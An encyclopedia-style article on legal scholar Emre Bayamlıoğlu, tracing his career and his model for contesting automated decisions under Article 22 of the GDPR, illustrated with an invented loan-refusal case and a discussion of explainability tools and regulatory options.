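# Emre Bayamlıoğlu: legal scholar of automated decisions and the right to contest them

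## Career, collaborators and the law on automated decisions

Emre Bayamlıoğlu is a Turkish-trained legal scholar who studies automated decisions, meaning cases in which a computer system settles whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or a cheaper insurance policy. He did most of this research at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and KU Leuven in Belgium, and he returns repeatedly to the question of what a person needs to know about such a decision before challenging it. In European Union law, the question arises mainly under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right to contest certain decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 does not set out what information people need to use that right, and Bayamlıoğlu's work is largely an attempt to specify it.

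### From copyright to automated decisions

Bayamlıoğlu studied copyright before he turned to automated decisions. According to Tilburg University, he graduated in law from Ankara University in 1997, completed a master's degree in law (LLM) in Southampton, and received a doctorate from Marmara University in Istanbul in 2007. Marmara's repository holds a thesis from that year, *Fikir ve sanat eserleri hukukunda teknolojik koruma*, roughly "Technological protection in copyright law". A Turkish library catalogue lists a book with the same title by İbrahim Emre Bayamlıoğlu.

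The thesis dealt with a problem that digital copying had created. Older copyright rules worked by controlling the distribution of scarce objects such as printed books and compact discs. A digital file costs almost nothing to duplicate, so publishers turned to digital rights management (DRM), software that controls what the holder of a copy can do with it, for instance by charging for each viewing. Lawmakers then protected the software through the 1996 treaties of the World Intellectual Property Organization, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act and the EU's 2001 Copyright Directive, which all provide for sanctions against people who get around it. The abstract ends with concerns about this arrangement, namely the ownership of information and the "automated application of legal rules".

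The second worry leads to the later work. Software that blocks someone from copying a chapter applies the publisher's version of the rule in advance, so the person can't make the copy and then try to persuade a court that the law allowed it. Legal scholars call this techno-regulation, which means steering people's behaviour through the design of technology instead of through written rules. A system that turns down loan applications raises much the same difficulty, usually with more at stake for the applicant.

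The thesis was also openly political. In its Turkish abstract, Bayamlıoğlu argued that the social and environmental costs of free-market policy had become unbearable by 2007, and that a copyright regime built on free-market rhetoric therefore needed criticism. He drew on the philosophy of technology and the sociology of knowledge to treat copyright, which lawyers normally class as private law, as a public question about who controls knowledge. He described the idea of "protection" as a paradox, since the law has to reward the people who create knowledge and also let everyone else use it. The same tension recurs in his later work on business secrecy, where software developers and their clients take the place of publishers.

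According to his Amsterdam University Press author page, Bayamlıoğlu helped found the Information Technology Law Institute at Istanbul Bilgi University before he moved to the Netherlands. From 2010 to 2015 he was an assistant professor at Koç University's law faculty, also in Istanbul. He then became a doctoral researcher for a second time, at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), where he stayed until 2020. While there, he was also an external fellow of the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

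Bayamlıoğlu published his first works on contesting decisions during his years at Tilburg. They include a short chapter, *On the possibility of normative contestation of automated data-driven decisions* (2018), and a longer article that developed it, *Contesting Automated Decisions* (2018). He also wrote *The 'rule of law' implications of data-driven decision-making* with his supervisor, Ronald Leenes. It discusses public authorities that derive their decision rules from data.

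Bayamlıoğlu moved to Leuven before he received the second degree. According to the Belgian research register researchportal.be (under *Emre Bayamlıoğlu*), he was a member of KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law from 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2022, and his fields are information law and intellectual property law. The entry lists one publication, *The right to contest automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2022), which appeared in the journal *Regulation & Governance* and is his best-developed treatment of Article 22. In 2023 he returned to Tilburg as a postdoctoral researcher in the law school's department of public law and governance.

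Bayamlıoğlu was able to take a postdoctoral post in Leuven before completing his Dutch doctorate because he had held a doctorate since 2007. "Dr." already appears before his name in the title of Tilburg University's announcement of the Dutch defence, *PhD Defense Dr. I.E. Bayamlioğlu*. Tilburg awarded the degree on 13 June 2023 for *Transparency for contesting automated decisions*, a thesis on how EU law helps and hinders the disclosure needed to challenge an automated decision. Leenes and Mireille Hildebrandt supervised the doctorate as its two *promotors*, the Dutch term for supervising professors.

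The 2023 position is his last publicly recorded post. It is the final entry on his Tilburg University profile, and he is not on LSTS's current *Members* list, which includes affiliated researchers as well as staff.

### The two supervisors

Ronald Leenes is professor of regulation by technology at TILT. According to Tilburg University, he directed the institute from September 2015 to February 2022, almost all of Bayamlıoğlu's time there as a doctoral researcher. Leenes has a long-standing interest in techno-regulation. In *Regulating the new* (2026), a textbook that grew out of a Tilburg master's course, he criticises the reflex of calling for new law whenever a new technology appears, and wants regulators to check first whether existing law is adequate. Bayamlıoğlu does this kind of analysis in his work on Article 22, where he tries to establish how much an existing provision can achieve.

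Mireille Hildebrandt held a research professorship on "Interfacing Law and Technology" in Brussels, where she also co-directed the LSTS research group from 2019 to 2024, according to the group's profile *Mireille Hildebrandt*. For thirteen and a half years she combined the professorship with a chair in the computing science institute at Radboud University in Nijmegen, from which she retired on 1 July 2024, according to the university's *News* page. Her article *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law* proposes "agonistic machine learning", which would require developers, lawyers and the people subject to a system's decisions to build adversarial questioning into its design. Bayamlıoğlu shares the premise that a decision is fully lawful only if someone can argue against it.

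### *Being Profiled*

In 2018 Bayamlıoğlu, Irina Baraliuc, Liisa Janssens and Hildebrandt edited *Being Profiled: Cogitas Ergo Sum*, a 144-page book marking ten years since *Profiling the European Citizen*, which Hildebrandt had edited with the Brussels legal scholar Serge Gutwirth. Profiling here means using data to sort people into types and predict what they will do. The editors wrote that the new book "celebrates and mourns" the growing relevance of the old one, since practices that the 2008 contributors had examined early on had become ordinary.

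The book's 23 contributors are lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. Instead of full-length articles, they wrote what the editors call provocations, which are pieces of about 2,000 words that each argue a single point. The subjects include political micro-targeting, data-driven infrastructure, "ethics-washing" (using ethical language to keep regulation away) and p-hacking (re-running a statistical analysis until something looks significant). Amsterdam University Press printed the hardcopy in a limited edition, which Bob van Dijk designed as a work of art, and planned to release the chapters for free in 2019.

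The Latin subtitle changes Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" to "you think, therefore I am". Hildebrandt's two-page opening piece, *Introitus* (2018), is subtitled "what Descartes did not get", and the editors phrase the underlying question about identity as "are we becoming what machines infer about us, or are we?" Bayamlıoğlu's own chapter is narrower and more practical. It starts from Leenes's argument in the 2008 volume that people whom a system judges by profile need to see both the relevant data and the rules for drawing inferences from them, because otherwise they cannot notice an unjust judgement or have it corrected.

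### What the GDPR provides

When Bayamlıoğlu arrived in Tilburg in 2015, the right to contest automated decisions, which he would study for the next eight years, was still in draft. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. As a regulation, it binds companies and public bodies in every member state directly, without national laws to implement it. It distinguishes the *data subject*, the person whose data are processed, from the *controller*, the company or public body that decides why and how to process them and is therefore responsible for the result.

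A bank that accepts loan applications online may use a model to turn each applicant's income, payment history and other details into a risk score, then automatically reject everyone above a certain score without an employee looking at the file. Under Article 22(1) of the GDPR, as adopted in 2016, the applicant has a right not to be subject to such a decision. The right applies only if there is a decision about the person, the decision rests solely on automated processing (which includes profiling), and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's recitals, which precede and explain its articles, give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. If a bank employee really weighs the case and has the power to depart from the score, the decision is no longer solely automated and Article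 22 does not apply.

The EU's data protection authorities have read the provision as a prohibition that applies even if nobody objects, although its wording as an individual right might suggest that the bank may go ahead until somebody does.

Article 22(2) then lifts the ban in three situations:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the data subject and the controller;
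- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards of its own;
- the data subject has given explicit consent.

These exceptions cover a good deal of ordinary commerce. A bank can argue that it could not handle thousands of online loan applications without automation, or it can put a consent box on the form. It is open to argument whether automation is "necessary" for the contract, and whether consent is free when the applicant has to give it to get the loan. Article 22(4) sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. Controllers may base an otherwise permitted decision on such data only with explicit consent or on a legal basis of substantial public interest, and in both cases with suitable safeguards.

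In practice, much therefore depends on what a person can do once an exception applies. When a controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to protect the data subject with suitable measures, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises. The authorising law sets the safeguards for those decisions, so a citizen refused a benefit by a fully automated system may have a stronger or weaker position than a rejected borrower, depending on the country.

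The controller's duties to inform people are in Articles 13 to 15, not Article 22. Article 13 covers data collected directly from the person and requires a notice at the time of collection. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as a credit agency, and normally requires the notice within a month. Article 15 lets people ask for access to their data at any time. If the controller uses automated decision-making of the kind Article 22 covers, all three articles require it to disclose that use and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", together with the significance and likely consequences of the automated decision-making for the person.

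Scholars have disputed how much this amounts to since before the GDPR applied. A notice under Article 13 usually reaches the applicant before any decision exists, so it can describe how the system works in general but can hardly give the reasons for one refusal. The recitals mention a right to an explanation of the decision reached, but recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights by themselves, and the legislature left the word "explanation" out of Article 22. Many scholars have therefore argued over whether a right to explanation exists at all. Bayamlıoğlu starts instead with the right to contest, which everyone agrees is in the text.

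The GDPR added that right in 2016 to an older rule on automated decisions. The Data Protection Directive of 1995, which the GDPR replaced, had its own version of the rule in Article 15, and the idea goes back to a French statute of 1978. Article 15 covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. It allowed exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, but not for consent. Because the 1995 law was a directive, each member state had to write the rule into its own law, and the results varied. Courts and regulators seldom applied it.

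The 1995 Directive also offered weaker remedies. If an automated decision about a contract did not give applicants what they had asked for, the controller had to take suitable measures. The Directive's only example was letting people put their point of view, which a bank could do by reading a letter from the applicant. Some countries went further. Under the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998, a person had 21 days after being notified of an automated decision to write to the controller and require it to reconsider. The GDPR added the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision across the EU, backed by fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

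## Automated decisions as rules that can be challenged

A person contesting a refused loan needs something specific to dispute, and the computer code is a poor target. Few applicants can read it, and a bank can treat someone badly even if its code has no bugs. In three works from 2018, Bayamlıoğlu proposed viewing an automated system as a kind of regulator that applies rules to facts about people. Someone who knows the rules can dispute them without knowing how the software computes its results, much as a citizen can dispute a statute or an official's use of it.

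### Written norms and learned norms

In their article on the rule of law, Bayamlioglu and Leenes class automated decision-making with legal effects as a type of techno-regulation. An automated decision steers people by determining what they are entitled to, which copy protection does not do, but in both cases somebody has built a norm into a machine.

Public bodies have traditionally designed these norms consciously. A benefits office might program its computer to refuse housing support to any household with more than €30,000 in savings. Claimants can look up the limit, compare it with their bank statements and ask a politician why it isn't €40,000. Increasingly, though, authorities use data science to devise the norms. The same office could run a learning algorithm on thousands of old files and find that people who moved house twice in a year were more often overpaid. It could then delay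 the claims of everyone who has moved that often, without any official having decided that moving house should count against a claimant.

Bayamlıoğlu and Leenes argue that this approach causes friction with the rule of law, and they group the problems as challenges to law as a normative, a causative and a moral enterprise. The article's abstract gives only these labels, but Bayamlıoğlu's chapter in *Being Profiled*, from the same year, deals with closely related problems. On the normative side, Bayamlıoğlu draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's point that facts alone don't give anyone a reason to act. Old files can show that frequent movers were overpaid more often, but someone still has to decide that this justifies delaying a claim. On the causative side, a learning system needs only a correlation, and Bayamlıoğlu warns that the input may have no link to a person's actual behaviour.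 The chapter comes closest to the moral challenge where Bayamlıoğlu calls for reasons that are ethically and socially acceptable as well as legal.

Other scholars make the same distinction between written and learned norms. In *Algorithmic regulation and the rule of law*, Hildebrandt calls the two kinds code-driven and data-driven regulation, and asks whether such technologies should count as law or only as regulation. The question matters for Bayamlıoğlu's comparison because a system can steer people as effectively as a statute without having its legitimacy. Zalnieriute, Bennett Moses and Williams compared preprogrammed rules with rules inferred from historic data across a range of countries, and concluded that automating government decisions can both strengthen and weaken rule-of-law values. In *From Rule of Law to Algorithmic Rule by Law*, Smuha (2024) took six principles that make up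 the rule of law in the EU and assessed how public authorities' reliance on algorithmic regulation can harm each one.

In his other two works of 2018, Bayamlıoğlu also applied the idea of a system as a regulator to private companies, because Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest their automated decisions. This right applies even though companies such as banks and insurers are not expected to get parliament's approval for their lending criteria.

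### Why the person affected knows too little

*Contesting Automated Decisions* begins with the obstacles to contesting a decision, which Bayamlıoğlu calls "informational asymmetries" and traces to opacity, weak or spurious causation, and bias. Economists have long used the idea of asymmetric information to describe deals in which one side knows more than the other. *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025), which builds on Bayamlıoğlu's analysis, traces the idea to George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", about used-car sellers who know which of their cars are bad.

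Opacity has several causes, which call for different remedies. Dirutigliano and Baldini use a classification by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, whom Bayamlıoğlu also cites. A company may hide how its system works to protect its intellectual property, in which case a court could order disclosure. The workings may be open but understandable only to people who can program, and then an expert can help. Or the system may be so complex that not even its developers can follow it, and neither a court order nor an expert will help the applicant much.

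Weak causation makes a decision hard to contest even when the company discloses everything. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention a finding that dog owners are, statistically, worse credit risks. Such a correlation can arise by chance or because a third factor affects both. An applicant who learned that her dog had counted against her would still have little to say in reply. She could object that the dog has nothing to do with her finances, but the lender could answer that the pattern holds across its customers.

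Bias enters through choices about which features to use, how to weight them and which data to train on. Dirutigliano and Baldini credit Bayamlıoğlu with observing that bias exists because somebody chose to consider one criterion and ignore another. A single applicant can hardly detect it, because she sees only her own refusal and not the thousands of other decisions that would reveal a pattern.

The two later writers use the asymmetry to argue for a right to explanation. They say that access to data does little for people who can't interpret it, and call for structured explanations that a person can act on. Bayamlıoğlu instead concludes in his article that effective contestation requires far more than disclosing algorithms. The model he then proposes includes information that no explanation of a computation would contain, such as who profits from the decision.

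### The four parts of the model

In his chapter in *Being Profiled*, Bayamlıoğlu calls the scheme a "Rule-based Model". A court applies norms to facts to reach a judgment, and a reader can check whether the judgment follows from them. Bayamlıoğlu wants to reconstruct automated decisions in the same form, so that the person affected can verify, interpret and dispute them. In his running example, a health insurance customer searches online for deep fryers. The insurer's system infers that she eats deep-fried food and classes her as a health risk, and her premium goes up.

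A challenger first has to know which features the system used and how much weight it gave each one. Some features are plain measurements, such as age or height. Others are constructed, and the chapter's examples include a person's educational level, whether they speak a dialect, and how intimate two people on a phone call are. The customer's fried-food habit is also constructed, because the insurer never observed what she ate.

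The norms come next, and they apply at two points. First, the system's builder must decide that a search for fryers is good enough evidence of a diet, and a challenger can attack that inference as inaccurate or unsuitable for the purpose. Second, a decision rule sets the premium for a given health risk. The insurer could be right about the diet and still have no good reason for the size of the increase. Someone challenging a lending decision can similarly ask what score an applicant needs and, as Bayamlıoğlu stresses, why that score is required.

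The model also covers the decision's context and further consequences: where the decision begins and ends, whether the system exchanges data with others, who learns of the outcome and what else they may use it for. He adds that people need to know why the system did not reach a different decision. If the customer is told only that she is a high risk, she doesn't learn why the insurer raised her premium instead of, say, asking for a medical check.

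The last part of the model covers the accountable actors. Bayamlıoğlu includes the brokers who supply the data, the people who design, program and run the system, the companies or public bodies that commission it, and the regulators. Their interests often conflict, and he considers the model incomplete without specifying who is responsible for what.

Much of this develops other people's ideas, as the chapter acknowledges. Leenes's 2008 demand corresponds to the features and the norms for choosing them, and Bayamlıoğlu added the decision rule, the context and the actors. He also drew on Reuben Binns's 2017 work on algorithmic accountability and public reason for the premise that algorithmic decisions always contain epistemic and normative assumptions that people can contest. (*Conceptualising Contestability (2021)*, on challenging algorithmic decisions, cites both men.) The two places where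 Bayamlıoğlu looks for norms reflect Binns's distinction between epistemic and normative assumptions, but he calls both normative because deciding what counts as sufficient evidence is also a choice about how to treat people. The purpose comes from Hildebrandt, who uses "actionable transparency" to mean transparency that helps people enforce their rights in practice. By that standard, the name of the responsible company may be more useful to the customer than a description of the algorithm.

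The chapter ends with four questions for whoever runs the system:

- Do the training data represent the person affected, and if not, how much does the difference matter given the decision's purpose and impact?
- Can the operator justify the consequences, on the basis of the features, with legally, ethically and socially acceptable reasons?
- Does the operator interpret and use the results in line with the purposes it declared?
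- Do people know how to contest the decision, and who is liable if they get too little information?

Following Hildebrandt, Bayamlıoğlu says that if those responsible can't answer, the decision may be unlawful in itself, or at least ethically questionable where it breaks no legal norm. This puts pressure on the operator, because if the insurer couldn't say how it had judged the customer's health, she would not have to prove that it had misjudged it.

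### A refused loan

An invented case shows how the parts work separately. A freelance translator applies online for a loan. The bank's model estimates a 14% risk that she will default, and the bank automatically refuses everyone above 12%, so it refuses her loan. The bank bought the model from a scoring company, which gets payment records from a data broker.

One of the features is "income stability", which the scoring company computes from how much monthly deposits vary. For an employee, erratic deposits may well indicate trouble at work. A translator's income is erratic because clients pay late, so the feature is weak evidence of whether she will repay. She can object on that ground and ask how many freelancers were in the training data. She may also find an ordinary mistake, such as an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone with the same name.

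Suppose she accepts the 14%. About 86 out of 100 applicants like her would then repay, and she has no loan only because the bank drew its line at 12%. It may have done so by weighing gains against losses. If the bank earns €900 when a customer repays and loses €6,600 when one defaults, lending is profitable on average as long as

(1 − *p*) × 900 > *p* × 6,600,

which is true for any *p* below 900/7,500, or 12%. With an assumed loss of €5,400, the limit would be 900/6,300, or about 14.3%, and the same woman with the same score would get her loan. The translator can therefore ask where the €6,600 comes from, and why the bank refused her outright when it could have offered a smaller loan. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe the choice of such a threshold as ultimately an ethical decision, because it fixes how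 many wrong refusals and how many bad loans the lender will tolerate.

The bank also passes the score to an insurer, which uses it to price her car insurance. She could accept the refusal and still object to this. The scoring company designed the score to predict whether people repay loans, and the GDPR's purpose limitation principle restricts reusing personal data for incompatible purposes.

She also has to direct each objection to the right party. The broker can correct the phone bill, the scoring company knows how it constructed "income stability", and the bank chose the 12%. If the bank replies that its own staff cannot explain the model, she can also challenge the decision on that ground, because the bank is the controller and is responsible for decisions it makes with a tool it cannot explain.

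The threshold is probably the hardest of these points to win. *Contestable Black Boxes (2020)* proposes building a contesting procedure into software, with the aim of checking afterwards whether a particular decision followed the relevant rules and regulations. By that test, the translator loses if the bank applied its 12% rule correctly and the rule was legal. Bayamlıoğlu's model also allows her to question the rule, but it offers little to judge the rule against, so it is more useful for identifying what a person might dispute than for deciding who should win. A court can say whether the bank's reasons are legally acceptable, but it is much less clear whether they are "socially acceptable", and lenders normally have wide freedom to decide how much risk they want.

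### Features without a meaning

Bayamlıoğlu concedes a more technical weakness. The model depends on a challenger being able to understand a feature once she knows about it, and with machine learning she often can't. Developers usually compress a large number of overlapping variables into fewer features, which may no longer correspond to anything physical. One such feature might combine night-time purchases, account balance and typing speed into a quantity that has no name. Even raw inputs can look absurd, and his examples include using spelling mistakes to predict whether someone is overweight and the length of a social media screen name to judge creditworthiness. He accepts that normative scrutiny of the features may be impossible with deep learning, which uses neural networks of many layers, mainly because nobody designed these systems to allow it.

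The concession applies to some systems more than others. Dirutigliano and Baldini quote the legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer, who points out that decision trees, which some loan application programs use, allow causal explanations once a developer has built the tree. Neural networks may not allow them, even for someone with complete information about how the networks operate. A regulator could preserve much of Bayamlıoğlu's model by requiring simpler systems for important decisions, even if they were less accurate.

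Researchers can also use various tools to explain a complex system's decisions after the fact. A counterfactual explanation finds a small change to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision. LIME, which is common in lending and hiring, feeds the model many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, showing which features raised or lowered the result for applicants similar to her. Anchors looks for a set of conditions under which the decision nearly always stays the same.

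Suppose LIME indicates that the translator would have had a better chance if she had asked for more money. Freiesleben and colleagues prove mathematically that such a conflict with common sense, even when common sense is right, shows only that the model errs somewhere near her case. The model may be wrong about an applicant who wants €500 more and right about her. Nearly every predictive model has errors of this kind, so the bank could admit the error and uphold the refusal.

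The tools also do little to explain what constructed features mean. LIME can show that the nameless mixture of purchases, balance and typing speed raised the translator's risk by three points, but that wouldn't help her dispute it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability address this problem more directly by trying to work out what the internal parts of a neural network represent. If they could reliably label the feature, she could begin the argument Bayamlıoğlu has in mind, about whether a lender ought to rely on it.

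Freiesleben and colleagues suggest evidence that avoids the problem of meaning. One kind is proof that an entry in the data is wrong. If the translator proves that the phone bill isn't hers, and correcting the data lowers her risk to 11%, the bank has to reverse its decision or doubt its own model. The researchers recommend letting applicants try alternative inputs to see whether a correction would matter. Another kind is information the model never considered, such as a signed two-year contract with a large client.

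The most original kind relies on the fact that developers could have built many equally good models. Random settings and habit affect which one they get, and models that perform equally well overall can disagree about an individual. Imagine that the bank repeats its development process 100 times, and that 62 of the resulting models put the translator above 12% and 38 put her below. Only one answer can be correct given her features, so either the 38 models that approve her or the 62 that refuse her are wrong. She can therefore argue, without understanding any of the features, that a model from this process has at least a 38% chance of getting her case wrong, provided that her data are accurate and the 100 models are a representative sample.

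Freiesleben and colleagues test decisions only against the decision-maker's own principles. They reason that most disputes end in negotiation rather than in court, and they explicitly set aside challenges to the principles themselves. The translator could therefore show that the bank was wrong by its own 12% standard, but not that the standard was unfair, which was half of what Bayamlıoğlu wanted her to be able to contest. She also depends on the bank for the evidence, since she can't train 100 credit models herself. Mike (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a legal perspective, arguing that explainable AI is necessary if disclosures are to support a challenge under Article 22(3), but insufficient without institutional safeguards such as genuine human oversight and impact assessments.

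## The right to contest an automated decision

In his 2018 works, Bayamlıoğlu described what a person needs to know to dispute an automated decision. In a later article in *Regulation & Governance* (online 2021, print October 2022), he argues that the GDPR already obliges banks, insurers and other controllers to make such disputes possible. He derives this duty from the word "contest" in Article 22(3), then asks how a controller could fulfil it when its system is too complicated for the person affected to understand.

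### From a right to a duty

The argument has four steps:

1. When a controller relies on a contract or on consent to automate a decision, Article 22(3) gives the person affected a right to contest it.
2. Contesting means more than objecting. The controller has to hear the objection on its merits and justify the decision.
3. Nobody can argue the merits without some way of assessing whether the reasons for the decision were legitimate and lawful.
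4. The controller must therefore make the decision contestable or stop automating it.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, because "contest" could mean less than Bayamlıoğlu takes it to mean. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, point out that under the United Kingdom's 1998 Act people could demand a new decision but had no way to assess the old one. If that were enough, the bank in the earlier example could run the translator's loan application through the same model and refuse it again. The wording of the GDPR favours Bayamlıoğlu's reading. It lists contesting separately from the older right to express a point of view, so contesting presumably adds something. He also cites the view, held in German law long before the GDPR, that people must understand a specific decision well enough to judge whether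 it is accurate and lawful.

Bayamlıoğlu borrows a distinction from continental contract law to show how strict the duty is. A doctor normally owes a patient an *obligation of conduct*, which means she must treat him with proper care but doesn't promise that he will recover. A carrier who agrees to deliver a piano owes an *obligation of result*, and careful driving is no defence if the piano never arrives. Bayamlıoğlu likens the duties to inform people in Articles 13 to 15 to obligations of conduct, and the right to contest to an obligation of result. The required result is a procedure in which someone hears and decides the objection, so the translator could still lose. But a bank that sent her forty pages of technical documentation would fail in its duty if she still had no way to object, and it could not plead that its model was too complex.

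This is an analogy, and the GDPR does not use either term. Article 22(3) requires "suitable measures", which suggests some room for judgement. A court could hold that a bank needs a working appeal procedure without also holding that it must give up every model it cannot fully justify.

### The dispute over explanation

It is disputed whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it does not, at least for individual decisions. They distinguish explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision, such as how much the translator's irregular income counted against her.

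The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding. The European Parliament wanted a right to explanation in the article itself, where it would have bound controllers. The Council, which represents the member states, put it in a recital in its 2014 draft, and the final text follows the Council. Wachter and colleagues conclude that the omission from the article was deliberate. They find no such right in Articles 13 to 15 either, partly because the phrase "envisaged consequences" refers to decisions not yet made. In their view, the GDPR gives people only a "right to be informed" about how a system works.

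Bayamlıoğlu considers this debate mostly irrelevant, because a person can receive a full explanation and still be unable to contest the decision. The bank might tell the translator exactly how its model arrived at a 14% risk of default and still give her nobody to argue with. He takes the absence of the word "explanation" from Article 22 as a sign that the legislature wanted to keep the choice of safeguards open. He holds that the article includes the right to explanation along with other ways of making a decision contestable.

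The drafting history fits that last claim poorly. Recital 71 lists explanation and challenge separately, and Parliament tried and failed to make explanation binding. Bayamlıoğlu's main argument still holds, though, because it needs only the word "contest", which the legislature kept. Wachter and colleagues come close to conceding it. They accept that one could call the right to contest meaningless for someone who cannot understand how the decision was made, and they suggest that courts might derive a right to explanation from it. They also consider it possible, but unlikely, that courts would derive one from the right of access in Article 15. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, did so in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

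Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, write from the United States, where most proposals at the time relied on system-wide measures such as audits and impact assessments. They argue that individuals should also have a right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the principle that people deserve a fair procedure when a decision seriously affects them. Bayamlıoğlu also treats Article 22 as a due process rule, but he concentrates on what the person needs to know, while Kaminski and Urban focus more on how the procedure is designed. They classify procedures by whether the law sets detailed rules or a general standard, and by whether it grants substantive rights as well as a hearing.

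One of their case studies, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, sets out a detailed procedure. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing, and the card company must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. The GDPR is much vaguer. It normally gives a controller a month to report what it has done about a request, but it doesn't specify who must hear the objection, what evidence counts or whether the decision stands in the meantime.

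### First-layer transparency

Bayamlıoğlu thinks the GDPR's ordinary information rights can be enough for simple systems. He calls this the first layer of transparency, where people can directly understand the information they get through the notices and access requests of Articles 13 to 15. He matches these provisions to the parts of his 2018 model. "Meaningful information about the logic involved" should cover the features and the decision rules. The "envisaged consequences" of a credit score include how long it remains valid and who else will see it. Controllers must also state their purposes, which helps reveal the aims behind a decision rule. The EU's data protection authorities have said that a vague purpose such as "improving users' experience" is not enough.

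Bayamlıoğlu quotes a useful test by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton for whether such information is good enough. The controller should give reasons that could be false, and there should be a natural way to dispute them and change the decision if they are false. "Our model found a high overall risk" fails this test, but "Your income varied by more than 40% over the past year" passes because the translator can reply with her bank statements.

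This layer becomes harder to provide as models become more complex. A model may contain so many interdependent rules that nobody could work through them, even if each rule is simple, or it may depend on correlations that make no sense to a human reader. Adaptive systems, which keep adjusting their own rules, are even harder to explain. If the bank's model changes every night, the translator can't use a correct explanation of Monday's refusal to predict what will happen if she applies again on Friday. Companies also want to keep their systems secret, which limits disclosure even where a model is simple enough to explain.

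### Second-layer transparency

Bayamlıoğlu holds that the right to contest still applies in these cases, but that the controller must then turn to a second layer of transparency made up of design choices, outside oversight and software tests. He finds the main legal basis for this in Article 25 of the GDPR, which obliges controllers to build data protection into their systems. He reasons that controllers must also build in the right to contest, because Article 25 refers to the requirements of the whole regulation.

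Developers can make a system easier to contest by allowing it only a few features or by choosing a readable type of model, such as a decision tree. They can also penalise complexity during training (regularisation), by selecting the model with the lowest value of

prediction error + *λ* × complexity,

where complexity might be the number of features in use, and a larger *λ* yields a simpler model. Another constraint is monotonicity, which means that raising an input can push the output in only one direction. With a monotonic model, the bank could rule out the oddity of an applicant improving her chances by asking for a larger loan.

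Bayamlıoğlu questions many developers' assumption that simpler models are, as a general rule, less accurate. He argues that a model with too many features can learn chance patterns in its training data and then do worse on new cases. He accepts that some problems need a complex model, and that Article 25 cannot always require a controller to use the most readable one because it takes feasibility and cost into account.

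Oversight adds records and inspectors without changing the model. The bank could log which version of the model it used to refuse the translator, on what inputs and under what rule. A designated body could inspect the system on behalf of applicants without making it public. The GDPR provides for voluntary certification and codes of conduct, and the data protection authorities require an impact assessment for any decision-making under Article 22. Bayamlıoğlu doubts that these authorities have the powers and staff for so much inspection. This is a serious difficulty for his scheme, because a person who can't examine the system herself depends on someone else to do it.

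Software tests can approximate a whole model with simpler rules or, as LIME does, find the features that mattered most in a single decision. Bayamlıoğlu wants controllers to use both, because the reasons for one refusal may not hold for the next applicant. His legal support is the phrase "at least the right to obtain human intervention" in Article 22(3). He reads it as making human intervention the minimum, so that a controller may also have to offer software-based ways of contesting. Grammatically, however, "at least" applies to all three rights listed there, not only to human intervention. Controllers can add software to human review but not replace human review with it.

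### Four regulatory options

Bayamlıoğlu combines the two layers into four options for regulators. He does not work through an example, but the translator's loan shows how the options differ.

The strictest option is to ban automated decisions when people cannot properly contest them and the benefits of automation don't justify the risks. Under such a ban, a bank could still calculate a score, but a loan officer would have to weigh the application. French law already prohibits automated judicial decisions that evaluate someone's personality.

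Under the second option, the bank may automate its lending if it takes suitable second-layer measures. It might limit the model to 15 features, hire an auditor to check whether "income stability" is a fair measure for freelancers, and test each disputed refusal to find which features caused it. The translator would learn that she was refused the loan because of her irregular deposits, and could dispute the use of that feature.

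The third option covers systems whose design regulators cannot or may not restrict, so outside testing is the only check. A tester could submit thousands of invented applications and see whether freelancers do worse than employees with the same repayment record. Bayamlıoğlu admits that such tests may show only whether the results meet minimum standards, such as non-discrimination. He therefore suggests suspending a decision as soon as someone challenges it, or making the controller prove that it was right. Suspension would help someone who has just lost their benefits, but not the translator, because suspending a refusal doesn't produce a loan. She would have to rely on the reversed burden of proof.

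The lightest option requires only first-layer information. It would suit a bank that scores applicants with a short table of points, which the translator could use to check her own result.

The third option is hard to reconcile with the obligation of result. Bayamlıoğlu writes that outside testing may fall short of full contestation, but by his earlier argument a bank that cannot offer full contestation has to stop automating. He also leaves open who decides which option applies to which system. He names some considerations, including the model's reliability and how much the decision matters to the person, but sets no thresholds and leaves the details to later research.

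### Ways around Article 22

None of these options helps if the decision falls outside Article 22, and a controller can try to keep it outside by adding a human who approves whatever the computer recommends. Bayamlıoğlu calls such nominal involvement a widely used loophole and objects that it defeats the purpose of the rule, because the European Commission had explained in 1992 that human decision-makers might defer too readily to software that looks objective. Wachter and colleagues report that Parliament had wanted to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final text has only "solely", which again does not help his argument.

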